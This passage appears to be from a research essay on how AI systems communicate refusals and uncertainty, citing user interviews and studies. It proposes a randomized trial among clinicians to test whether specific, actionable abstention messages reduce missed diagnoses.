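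Interviews about an AI for policy and development research give some idea of what people might do after a refusal. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that most participants appreciated the system's explanations of why it couldn't answer, and some took them as an invitation to rephrase the question. One participant warned that if the system kept saying "I don't know", they would simply use Google, where they would get an answer without any gate, perhaps from a worse source.

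Vague doubt about an AI's answers doesn't seem to help people make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they had no way to tell which answers to reject.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stated reason on what people decide. The financial experiment measured decisions, but it explained only the general policy, not why the model withheld a particular result. A reason is most likely to change behavior when it gives the reader something to do. For example, the message "The model defers to you" could become "Pneumonia not assessed because the X-ray is blurred; the patient may still have it." A doctor who reads that can order another X-ray or listen to the patient's chest, and is less likely to mistake the missing score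 for a low one.

Researchers could test this by randomly giving clinicians one message or the other and counting the treatments they miss. Jabbour and colleagues calculated that they needed about 250 clinicians to detect a 10-point change in diagnostic accuracy, and gave each participant a $50 gift card. A trial of the wording would probably need more people, because the difference between two messages is likely to be smaller, but the expense would still be small compared with the harm of showing the wrong message to every doctor who uses the system.
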